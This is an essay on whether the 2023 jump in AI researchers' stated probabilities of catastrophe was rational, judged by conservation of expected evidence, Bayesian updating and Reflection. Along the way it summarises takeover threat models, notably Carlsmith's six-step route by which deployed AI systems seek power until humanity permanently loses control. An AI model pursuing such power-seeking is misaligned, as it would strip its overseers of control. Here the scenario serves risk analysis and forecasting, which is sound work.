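# Conservation of expected evidence as a test of the 2023 rise in AI risk estimates

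## The 2023 rise in stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory. It implies that someone who handles evidence consistently cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. In 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT and the language model GPT-4 came out, a number of prominent AI researchers said in public that AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Several of them gave a probability, and in a few cases it was well above what the same person had believed a year or two before. Whether that rise made sense is still a live question. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that such numbers set off an online panic in September 2026. The theorem suggests testing the 2023 rise by looking at how the probabilities changed afterward.

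### From ChatGPT to the end of 2023

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. Mannie (2023) reported for Global News that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 33,000 people had signed it by July, according to ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023).

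At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for the deep learning work that underlies the new systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published another open letter, in which the signatories said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with hundreds of other researchers, while LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

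Bengio's change of mind is the best documented of these. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes looking for ChatGPT's failures when it first came out, and finding some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning. He grew more worried over the winter and spring, and signed the letter asking for a pause.

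By the summer of 2023, AI researchers were asking one another for their "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Bengio told ABC News that his was around 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a range of 10% to 25% that year. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still quoted that range.

### What event the figures describe

Stated figures like these are probabilities of AI catastrophe that people have given in public or in a survey. They do not all concern the same catastrophe. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over its own affairs. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as mass death. *List of p(doom) values*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, warns that people often leave out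 the time horizon too.

The quotations in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* show the differences clearly. The web page accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the selection leans towards people who are worried.

| Person | Figure given in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years |
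| Victoria Krakovna | about 20% | She herself dies from AI before 2100 |
| Yoshua Bengio | about 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Jan Leike | 10% to 90% | p(doom), with no definition |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | "AI doom", with no definition |
| Dan Hendrycks | above 80% | p(doom), with no definition |

Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, answered several versions of the question on one occasion. He put the chance of mass death at 20%, of an AI takeover at 22%, and of ruin of some kind at 46%. He thought that a takeover might well leave most people alive. If someone else gave a figure of 46%, the difference from his 20% may reflect a different question rather than a disagreement. Similarly, one person's figure for extinction in 2021 and figure for "doom" in 2023 can differ by a factor of two without any change of mind.

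Stated probabilities are also ambiguous about what people assume humanity will do, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes a complaint about this. A high figure may come from someone who thinks the world cannot prevent the catastrophe or from someone who thinks it can but won't, and the number alone doesn't show which.

### Who gave a figure both before and after

Showing that someone's probability rose requires two estimates from that person, and most of the well-known people of 2023 have only one on record. Three cases illustrate the available evidence.

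Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and that it had been about 20% two years earlier. That is the largest jump on record from a prominent researcher in the period, but he gave the earlier figure from memory in 2023, and people's memories of their own past opinions are not very reliable.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith provides a better pair of estimates because he published each one when he made it. In a report released in April 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In a note added in May 2022, he raised it to above 10%. Unusually, both estimates cover the same event and deadline. But he made the revision six months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not prompt it, as it did the increases in other people's estimates.

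Bengio seems to have given no probability of catastrophe before 2023, but he does report a large change in his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. In his essay on the psychology of AI researchers, the old estimate was "decades to centuries" and the new one is 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In the FAQ, he remembers the old estimate as 20 to 100 years and attaches 95% confidence to the new one. Both accounts are from 2023, so his recollection of his earlier view is a little imprecise.

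The change in timing matters more than it may seem to. ABC News reported some of the inputs to Bengio's 20%: a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a better than 50% chance that somebody, or the AI itself, then turns it against humanity at scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off the attack. In the FAQ Bengio sets out a formula of the same shape:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

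A means that affordable superhuman AI arrives within ten years, B that somebody instructs it to do something catastrophic, C that somebody makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D that existing defences are enough. B and C are conditional on A, D is conditional on A and at least one of B and C, and all four assume no relevant change in regulation. If P(A) and P(D) are 0.5 and P(B) and P(C) are 0.55 each, the chance of B or C given A is about 0.8 and the risk is about 20%. The values for B and C are only a guess that fits what he told ABC News. If he had given A a 5% chance in 2021, which would fit someone who expected to wait between 20 and 100 years, the risk would have been 2% with everything else unchanged.

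A person's estimated probability of AI catastrophe within ten years can rise tenfold entirely because they expect AI to arrive sooner, while their estimate with no deadline need not change much. When someone raises their estimate without saying what period it covers, it is hard to know whether they now think AI is more dangerous or just expect it sooner.

Hinton seems to have given no figure before 2023 that could be compared with his later warnings. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 but seems to have given no new number that year. Surveys had asked much larger groups of AI researchers the question since before ChatGPT, so this report relies more on them later.

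### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A stated figure is meant to report a credence, but it can be inaccurate. In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes days when he cannot see how AI could go well and others when the argument for doom strikes him as oddly specific, so the number he would give depends partly on the day. Axios suggests that inside AI laboratories, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for not really knowing.

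A person's prior is their credence in a claim before they see a piece of evidence, and their posterior is their credence afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior depends on the prior and on how probable the evidence was if the claim is true, compared with how probable it was if the claim is false.

Take someone who in 2021 has a credence of 10% that AI will cause a catastrophe. They think that if the world is headed for one, there is a 60% chance of seeing a model as good as GPT-4 by the spring of 2023, because fast progress leaves less time for safety work. If the world is not headed for a catastrophe, they put that chance at 30%. Then the model appears. Their posterior should be

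(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.06 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.18

or 18%. The evidence was twice as likely on one hypothesis as on the other, and it takes the credence from 10% to 18%. Someone who started from the same place and jumped to 40% would have overreacted, meaning that they moved their credence further than the evidence warrants. Someone who crept up to 11% would have underreacted, or moved it less far than the evidence warrants.

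The same arithmetic applies to the real cases. Carlsmith's move from 5% to 10% requires evidence a little more than twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Hendrycks's move from 20% to 80% requires evidence sixteen times as likely. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd over two years, since four independent pieces of news, each twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe, would together be sixteen times as likely.

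In practice, nobody can look up probabilities like the 60% and the 30%. People who agree on every fact about GPT-4 can disagree about how much more probable it was on one hypothesis than on the other, and so about whether someone's change in estimate was sensible or an overreaction. They can even disagree about which direction the estimate should move. Carlsmith notes that some of the most worried people were slightly encouraged by how sympathetic the world turned out to be to their concerns.

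### Three readings of the rise

People may have overreacted. A machine that holds a conversation is more vivid than an argument about future machines, and vividness can move a credence further than it should. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and compares it to a fear of flying. A nervous passenger's estimate of the chance of a crash goes up once the plane is in the air, but the passenger would be wrong to treat that as information. Experts also influenced each other a lot in those months. Their resignations and signed letters are real evidence for an outsider. But if each expert took the others' alarm as independent confirmation, when all of them were responding to the same two products, they would have counted the same news several times.

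On another reading, the news was surprising and people raised their estimates about as much as it warranted. Bengio calls ChatGPT's mastery of language completely unexpected for him and many others. He had believed that human-level AI would need ingredients that were still missing, but then he saw reasoning improve in a system that, as far as he could tell, differed from earlier ones mainly in computing power, training time and data. For someone with that prior, the improvement implies shorter timelines, which in turn imply a higher risk.

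The remaining possibility is that people were late to account for information that was already available. Carlsmith largely explains his own change this way. His 2021 report gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe. Together these imply that if such systems did arrive, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined actually facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that figure implied. He could notice this mismatch by comparing two of his own numbers, without any new evidence. He writes that the language models of 2023 surprised his gut but not his explicit beliefs, because the trend of improvement with scale had been public since at least 2020.

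Bengio's account supports both this reading and the previous one. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that AI systems beyond human control could threaten humanity's existence. He followed the argument but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is hard to classify for similar reasons. In *On being wrong about AI*, he admits that he failed to foresee the boom in generative AI. But he also recalls wondering, years earlier, why the experts weren't already trying something similar with the text on the Internet, and assuming that they had a good reason.

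The readings disagree about which estimate, if either, was wrong. If people overreacted, their estimate after GPT-4 was too high. If they were late to react, their earlier estimate was too low, and the new one might be right or still too low. If the response was fitting, both estimates were reasonable when they were made. The people's own accounts don't settle the question. Bengio says that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking. Carlsmith asks whether his growing worry was properly Bayesian and answers "maybe", then says he suspects it wasn't.

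The proposed test therefore examines how the figures changed after 2023. If the 2023 figures were sound, nobody at the time should have been able to predict whether they would later rise or fall on average.

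## What conservation of expected evidence forbids and what it allows

Consider again the person whose credence in an AI catastrophe went from 10% to 18% when GPT-4 appeared. In 2021 they had given such a model a 60% chance of appearing if the world was headed for catastrophe and 30% if it wasn't, or 33% overall. That left a 67% chance that it would not appear, and their posterior would then have been (0.10 × 0.40) ÷ 0.67, or about 6%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each was, is

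0.33 × 0.182 + 0.67 × 0.060 ≈ 0.10

So in 2021 this person could be sure that their credence was about to change and still expect it to be 10% on average, the same as it was then.

### The proof

The same thing happens with any numbers. Let H be the claim and E the evidence. Either E turns up or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

Each term on the right equals a posterior multiplied by the chance of ending up with it:

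P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is the prior and the right side is the average posterior, which proves the theorem for two outcomes. If the evidence has more than two possible outcomes, the right side has more terms and the argument is the same.

Rearranging the equation shows that the chance of a rise times its size equals the chance of a fall times its size. In the example, a 33% chance of going up by about 8 points offsets a 67% chance of going down by about 4.

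Evidence therefore can't count in one direction only. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates this with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches supposedly took care to look virtuous. Carlsmith overheard something similar in 2018 from a person worried about AI, who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for reassurance. Anyone who became more worried because of GPT-4 should have been prepared to worry a little less if it had been disappointing.

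A person's credence goes through many such steps as news arrives. Today's credence is the average of what tomorrow's might be, and tomorrow's will be the average of what the next day's might be, so today's is also the average of what the credence might be on any later day. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value.

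A martingale can rise for a long time. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst watches a series of trials that each succeed or fail. The analyst gives 50% credence to each of two hypotheses: that the success rate is exactly one half, or that it could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. They then see five successes in a row. The first changes nothing, because both hypotheses gave it a probability of one half, but each of the next four raises their credence in the second hypothesis, until it reaches 84%. They now think a sixth success has a probability of 80%. A success would raise their credence to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 60%, so the average, weighted by probability, is still 84%. Their credence has risen four times in a row and will probably rise again, without their making any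 mistake.

### Earlier versions of the principle

Yudkowsky gave the theorem its name, but the mathematics is much older. Metodiev and colleagues cite work on martingales by Paul Lévy and Jean Ville from the 1930s, and quote the probabilist Joseph Doob's remark in 1971 that the game people play with nature as they learn is a fair one. In 1983 the statistician Michael Goldstein applied the idea to a person's beliefs about their own future beliefs. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related principle in 1984 and called it Reflection:

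P(A | my later credence in A is r) = r

Under Reflection, if all you learned was that you would later have a credence of 30% in something, you should have a credence of 30% in it now. If you are unsure what your later credence will be, your present credence should be the probability-weighted average of the possibilities. Pruss (2015) points out in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle* that this is the same as the martingale property for someone who is certain to remain rational.

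Reflection differs from the theorem in one respect. It is about the credences a person will in fact hold, whereas the theorem is about the posteriors they would reach by applying Bayes' rule to each possible piece of evidence. For a perfect Bayesian these are the same. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, found it odd that critics of Reflection had not also attacked Bayes' rule, since anyone who always updates by the rule automatically satisfies a general form of Reflection. Ordinary people's credences can differ from the posteriors Bayes' rule would give them, and most objections to Reflection are about this gap.

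Van Fraassen illustrates a violation with a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock news and will revise it overnight, following a manual. Someone reads the manual and finds that the figure will be below 20% by eight the next morning, whatever data come in during the night. That person can tell that the forecaster's method is flawed without knowing whether it will rain. This makes the principle attractive for probabilities of AI catastrophe, because nobody can wait for the outcome and then grade the forecasts.

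A betting argument also supports conservation of expected evidence. Suppose someone whose credence in a catastrophe is 10% expects it to average 18% next year. They should be willing to sell a ticket today for $10 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and to buy it back next year for $18 on average. They therefore expect to lose $8. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) credits a more careful version of this argument to Goldstein and van Fraassen. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on it, partly because it assumes an oversimplified theory of how people make decisions.

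### Foreseeable direction without foreseeable drift

People often take the principle to mean that a rational person can't tell which way they will move next. Carlsmith corrects this with the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that their credence will go up, by one point, to 100%. There is a 1% chance that it will go down by 99 points. The direction is almost certain, but the expected drift, which is the average change, is zero:

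0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

They can't save time by moving to 100% now, because that would ignore the 1% of cases in which the newspaper has bad news.

A coherent credence is as likely to go up as down at each step only in special cases, such as when it is 50% and the possible evidence is symmetrical. Otherwise people should usually expect to move towards what they already think likely. Carlsmith imagines a scientist who doesn't believe in God but would change her mind if God appeared in a tower of flames. Each moment without flames should make her very slightly more confident that God doesn't exist, and she can predict that it will. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely should ordinarily expect to become slightly less worried over time, with a small chance of becoming much more worried.

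There are exceptions, and Carlsmith takes two of them from the researcher Katja Grace. In one, you are in a boat going down a river, and you are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is, you think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your credence that you will die is therefore 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%. After a mile, there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and it will fall to zero. You will probably survive, but you will also probably be more worried in a mile than you are now. If the waterfall is there, it is probably too small to kill you, so the most likely path for your credence is 8%, then 10%, then zero.

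The other case is a car trip planned for three o'clock, with a 10% chance of being cancelled. Say the risk of an accident, if you go, is 1 in 1,000. In the morning, your credence in having one today should be 0.9 in 1,000. As three o'clock approaches and the trip isn't cancelled, it rises to 1 in 1,000. Once you are driving, it falls as less of the journey remains, reaching about 0.5 in 1,000 halfway there if the road is equally dangerous throughout. The small chance of a crash, which would raise the credence to 100%, balances the steady decline.

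In both cases, a moderate risk depends on something likely but not certain, and the uncertainty about that is resolved first. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI have this structure. A person may expect human-level AI within a few decades, think it will probably be safe, and doubt that anyone can learn much about its safety in advance. That person should expect to worry more as the technology gets nearer. But the boat example works only if the passengers can't hear from far away whether the waterfall is big. If good evidence about AI safety comes early, that person should expect it to be reassuring, and their estimate of the risk may well fall from the start.

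The predictable rise also can't take an estimate above the risk given that advanced AI arrives. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of advanced AI by 2070 at 65% and the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If he had learned only that such AI was certain to arrive by then, his estimate of catastrophe should have risen to 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 8%, but it rose above 10%. The rest of the increase needs another explanation, such as surprising evidence or a mistake in the original figure.

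### How much a credence can be expected to grow

The theorem also limits the chance of large increases in credence. Carlsmith states, without proving it, that you should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that your credence will grow x-fold.

The proof is short. Call the present credence p, and let R be the event that the credence at some point reaches x times p. When it first does so, the person will think that H has a probability of at least xp, and if they trust their future updating, they should accept that figure now on the assumption that R occurs. So

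p = P(H) ≥ P(H and R) = P(R) × P(H | R) ≥ P(R) × xp

Dividing both ends by xp gives P(R) ≤ 1/x. This bound holds however long the person waits, and whether or not the credence later falls. Ville proved a general version of this inequality in his 1939 thesis.

The table gives the largest chance that a coherent person can assign to ever reaching a higher credence.

| Credence now | Ever reaching 10% | Ever reaching 20% | Ever reaching 50% | Ever reaching 80% |
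|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1.25% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 6.25% |
| 10% | already there | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 20% | already there | already there | 40% | 25% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% but sees a fair chance of putting it at 10% in a few years has inconsistent beliefs, unless "a fair chance" means 10% or less. The same rule applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance. Lowering their risk estimate to 99% would mean raising that chance a hundredfold, to 1%, so they should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall that far.

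The limits in the table are generous because they allow the credence to fall to zero if it doesn't rise. Suppose someone at 1% can't imagine any evidence that would take them below 0.5%. For the average to be 1%, their chance of ever reaching 2% can be no more than one in three.

A single large change is therefore weak evidence that someone violated conservation of expected evidence. Carlsmith should have given his estimate at most a 50% chance of doubling, and events with a 50% chance are common. Hendrycks should have given his reported move from 20% to 80% at most a 25% chance. It would be stronger evidence if someone had written down a probability for such a change beforehand and that probability broke the rule. The martingale property also implies how much total squared movement a coherent person should expect, and economists have built a statistical test on this.

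### An average by the person's own lights

The averages so far all use the person's own probabilities, and the theorem does not guarantee that the evidence will match them. If the claim is true, evidence for it will turn up more often than the person expected, and their credence will tend to rise.

There is a simple formula for how much. Suppose that by the person's lights an outcome has probability m and leads to posterior q. By Bayes' rule, its probability if H is true is mq/p. Averaging q with these new weights gives the average of q² divided by p, and the average of q² equals p² + V, where V is the variance of the possible posteriors (the average squared distance from p). Therefore

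average posterior if H is true = p + V/p

average posterior if H is false = p − V/(1 − p)

In the GPT-4 example, V is about 0.0033. The person who started at 10% would move, on average, to about 13.3% if the world was headed for catastrophe and to about 9.6% if it wasn't. Since they think the second possibility is nine times as likely, the weighted average is 10%. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with two rival models at 50% each. If the expected posterior for one model is 60% when that model is true, it must be 40% when that model is false.

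Forecasts are easy to misjudge in hindsight. Once the answer is known, sensible forecasters will usually seem to have moved towards it in small steps. Someone who was more confident in it all along will seem to have been ahead of them, but may only have been overconfident and lucky.

Someone with a different prior can predict drift in another person's credence without hindsight. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that, under certain conditions, if Anne and Bob start from different priors, Anne expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer to her prior. Suppose that Bob is the person at 10% and that Anne is at 50% but agrees with him about how likely GPT-4 was on each hypothesis. She expects his credence after the spring of 2023 to average 0.5 × 13.3% + 0.5 × 9.6%, or about 11.5%. Someone at 1% expects it to average about 9.7%. These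 observers expect Bob to drift in opposite directions even though he is perfectly coherent. So if people who were already very worried in 2021 correctly predicted that everyone else would move towards their view, that doesn't show that everyone else was reasoning badly.

Coherence is also different from calibration. A coherent person's estimates obey the rules of probability, while a calibrated person's estimates match the frequencies, so that events they give 5% happen about 5% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of a hundred unrelated events, and 30 of them happen. As the results come in, the forecaster's average estimate rises from 5% to 30%. Somebody with better statistics could have predicted this drift, but the forecaster broke no rule of probability and simply started with a poor prior. A hundred results are enough to discover that. An AI catastrophe is a single event,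 so there is no track record on the same question to help show whether a drift in someone's estimate came from incoherence, a bad prior or surprising news.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof is beyond dispute, but it applies to people who update by Bayes' rule, on true evidence, over possibilities they have already considered. Philosophers have found many cases in which a real person should expect their credence to move in a predictable direction. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample to Reflection.

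One kind involves forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner and are certain of it. In a year you will have forgotten what you ate tonight, and will remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten. You can foresee that your credence will fall from nearly 100% to 10%, but it would be silly to lower it now. Briggs replies that forgetting isn't updating by Bayes' rule, so a principle restricted to people who expect to follow the rule doesn't apply. Van Fraassen would rather keep Reflection as it is. He thinks it would be sensible to say a year later that you have an opinion about how often you ate spaghetti, but none about that particular day. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats van Fraassen's forward-looking principle as one about learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking one.

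Restricting the principle seems the better reply for estimates of AI risk, because people keep giving figures after they have forgotten their reasons. Someone who once worked through a detailed argument and now remembers only that it was alarming, or only that it had a flaw, is no longer using the same evidence.

A more serious difficulty arises when you distrust your later self. Maher mentions a driver who will be sure after ten drinks that it is safe to drive. Briggs discusses the philosopher David Christensen's example of an imaginary drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are going to take the drug, you know you will be confident that you can fly, but you shouldn't be confident of it now.

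Van Fraassen has two answers to such cases. If the drug leaves you unable to form a considered opinion, then what you say under its influence isn't your opinion, and Reflection doesn't apply to it. If you will still be able to think, he says you should commit now to changing your mind only for good reasons, and make allowance for the drug. He compares this to people who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains and learn to wait for a stronger pain when the condition gets worse. The second answer seems too optimistic about what people can control. An expert who fears being carried along by colleagues' alarm may be right to fear it, and resolving to resist may not help.

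Briggs has a more practical answer, which is to put the expected error into the equation:

P(A | my later credence in A is r) = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect a later credence of r to exceed what your evidence will then support. In the example, a very persuasive magician called Persi is about to tell you how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows. If he doesn't, he will guess, and you will believe him completely either way. If he says heads, your credence in heads will be 100%, but it should be 95%, because there is a 10% chance that he is guessing and half of his guesses are wrong. So D is 5 points, and if you learn only that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should now be 95%.

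Averaging Briggs's equation over all the credences you might end up with shows that your expected later credence equals your present one plus the average of D. If you expect to overreact by 5 points on average, you should expect your credence to rise by 5 points. This is coherent, and Briggs calls it self-doubt. If you think you are as likely to overreact as to underreact, and by similar amounts, the errors cancel and you should expect no drift. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He adds that if he would count his future alarm as a reason to worry now, he must also be ready to count future calm as a reason to relax.

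Self-doubt does not always excuse expecting to change one's mind. Briggs considers a scientist at a small university who believes they have made a great discovery, and who knows that most scientists in that position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Some philosophers think the scientist should keep their current credence until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks they should lower it now. Briggs must be right if the later doubts will be justified, because knowing that good contrary evidence is coming is already a reason to doubt the discovery.

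The theorem also assumes that the person has thought of all the possibilities. Metodiev and colleagues state that it applies only if the analyst has completely specified the rival accounts of the world. Someone in 2015 who had never considered that a program trained to predict text might learn to reason had given that idea no probability, so it had no posterior to include in the average. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability to move from the old hypotheses to a new one like that.

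The usual remedy is to reserve some probability for possibilities one hasn't thought of. Suppose someone gives 80% to AI being built in one of the ways they have imagined, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and 20% to some other way, with a 15% risk. Their overall credence in catastrophe is 7%. They will move to 15% if an unforeseen method takes over and to 5% if not, and the weighted average of the two is still 7%. But the 15% is the risk from a technology they can't describe, and it is hard to see how anyone could have good grounds for it. Van Fraassen's general form of Reflection requires only that your present opinion lie within the range of opinions you might come to hold, and it doesn't require you to update by Bayes' rule. By that standard, someone who is sure that every new idea will make them more worried should be more worried now, even if they can't predict the ideas in detail.

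People also lack the computing power to be good Bayesians. Carlsmith mocks the opposite assumption in a dialogue where someone is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person says 1 in 10^50, then changes it to 1 in 10^40 a few seconds later. A coherent person would have given this ten-billion-fold increase a chance of at most one in ten billion. The only thing that went wrong is that the person made up a number and then thought for a moment. Troffaes and Goldstein point out that people are free to think further about information they already have and change their judgement, and that the usual theory of probability does not require their later opinions to match their earlier conditional ones. Grace suggests that a person may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so the number they give depends on which part.

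The best reply is that thinking can be treated much like evidence. Before you calculate the thousandth digit of pi, it is reasonable to give a 10% chance that it is a 7. The calculation will move you to 0% or 100%, but the probability-weighted average is still 10%, although a perfect Bayesian would have known the digit from the start. Similarly, if you expect that an afternoon of careful thought would leave you more worried about AI on average, you have a reason to be more worried before you begin. But you can't make an old, careless estimate careful after the fact. Carlsmith's advice in that case is to say "oops" and adopt the better estimate, even if the size of the change makes your former self look like a bad Bayesian.

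Ambiguous evidence is the hardest case. Suppose a newcomer to American politics is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns make people safer, and sees no connection between the two questions. They should then be 50% confident that the answers match, meaning that both are yes or both are no. They also know that people who get involved in politics tend to adopt one party's whole set of opinions. Suppose they are equally likely to end up at 80% on both questions or at 20% on both, and will still see no connection between them. Their average credence on each question stays at 50%, but in either case their credence that the answers match will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, which is a rise of 18 points that they can foresee.

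One response is that the newcomer should already suspect a connection. If the conservatives are right about abortion, perhaps they have better judgement generally and are right about guns too. That would raise the starting figure, but it would have to reach 68% to remove the drift, and the facts about who votes for whom hardly justify that. Another response is that the newcomer will be irrational and believe what their friends believe.

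A third possibility is that the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves a rational person unsure what credence it supports. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument has a flaw, and would find the flaw half the time if there was one. There is then a 25% chance that they find a flaw and raise their credence to 100%. If they look and find nothing, they should lower it to 33%, which makes the average 50%. But a reader who finds nothing may still have a vague feeling that something is wrong, and not know whether it means anything. If the feeling leads them to settle on 40%, their average posterior is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40%, or 55%, so looking for flaws will tend to make them more confident that arguments are flawed.

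If a person satisfies the usual conditions for finding information worth having, then provably their credences can have expected drift only when they are rationally unsure what the rational credence is. A defender of the principle can answer that a reader who knows about the drift should correct for it by subtracting Briggs's D. But to work out D, the reader has to know what the evidence supports, and they don't know that when the evidence is ambiguous. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe is ambiguous. Someone who spends a year looking for holes in the case for doom, or in the case against it, could move in a foreseeable direction without taking any clearly unreasonable step.

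## Whether the 2023 rise could have been foreseen

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, Carlsmith argued that many newly worried people could have been worried earlier. His argument applies to people who had expected AI to improve about as much as it did, but whose risk estimates still rose sharply when they saw the improved AI. A risk estimate should already account for how you would react to something you expect to see, so if their new estimates were better justified, their earlier ones were too low.

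### Fear at a distance

Carlsmith's example involves GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your credence today should be

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42

or 42%. But you may not know how you will react. With the machine still years away, you guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would mean only a 20% chance of catastrophe, so you arrive at

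0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.18

Then GPT-6 turns out as you expected, and your estimate jumps from 18% to 50%. Eight points of that are harmless, because a coherent person would also have gone from 42% to 50%. The other 24 points come from misjudging what you would think once you saw GPT-6.

Carlsmith's explanation is that people leave their gut feelings out of estimates they make while an event is still distant. He compares them to young men who enlist at the start of a war. If asked, they would have agreed that the trenches would be miserable and that some of their friends would die, but the trenches shocked them anyway.

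He also caught himself doing it. In April 2023, a paper described 25 AI characters organising a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town resembling the computer game The Sims. Reading about it made him more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. The paper therefore gave him almost no information that he didn't already accept.

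Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT may have been partly similar. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his first response as "visceral" and reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Unlike Carlsmith, though, Bengio says he hadn't expected anything so good, so his gut wasn't simply catching up with his beliefs.

### Carlsmith's 5%

The estimate that Carlsmith came to regret is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which breaks the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

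1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing something like a trillion dollars of damage.
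5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying all six gives about 5%. The first step had a probability of 65%, which leaves about 8% for the other five together. If those five had been equally likely, each would have had a probability of about 60%. Raising each of them to 70% would have changed the total to

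0.65 × 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. Few people could say with any confidence whether such a step deserves 60% or 70%, yet the difference is enough to account for Carlsmith's revision to above 10%.

In the 2021 online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader already thought that 95% was far too much confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070. The reader asked what evidence would raise the estimate above 6% or so if the existing evidence couldn't, and suspected that splitting the argument into so many stages had pushed the answer down. Carlsmith replied that not splitting it up can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added that he wasn't firmly committed to the numbers and that his range was 0.1% to 40%.

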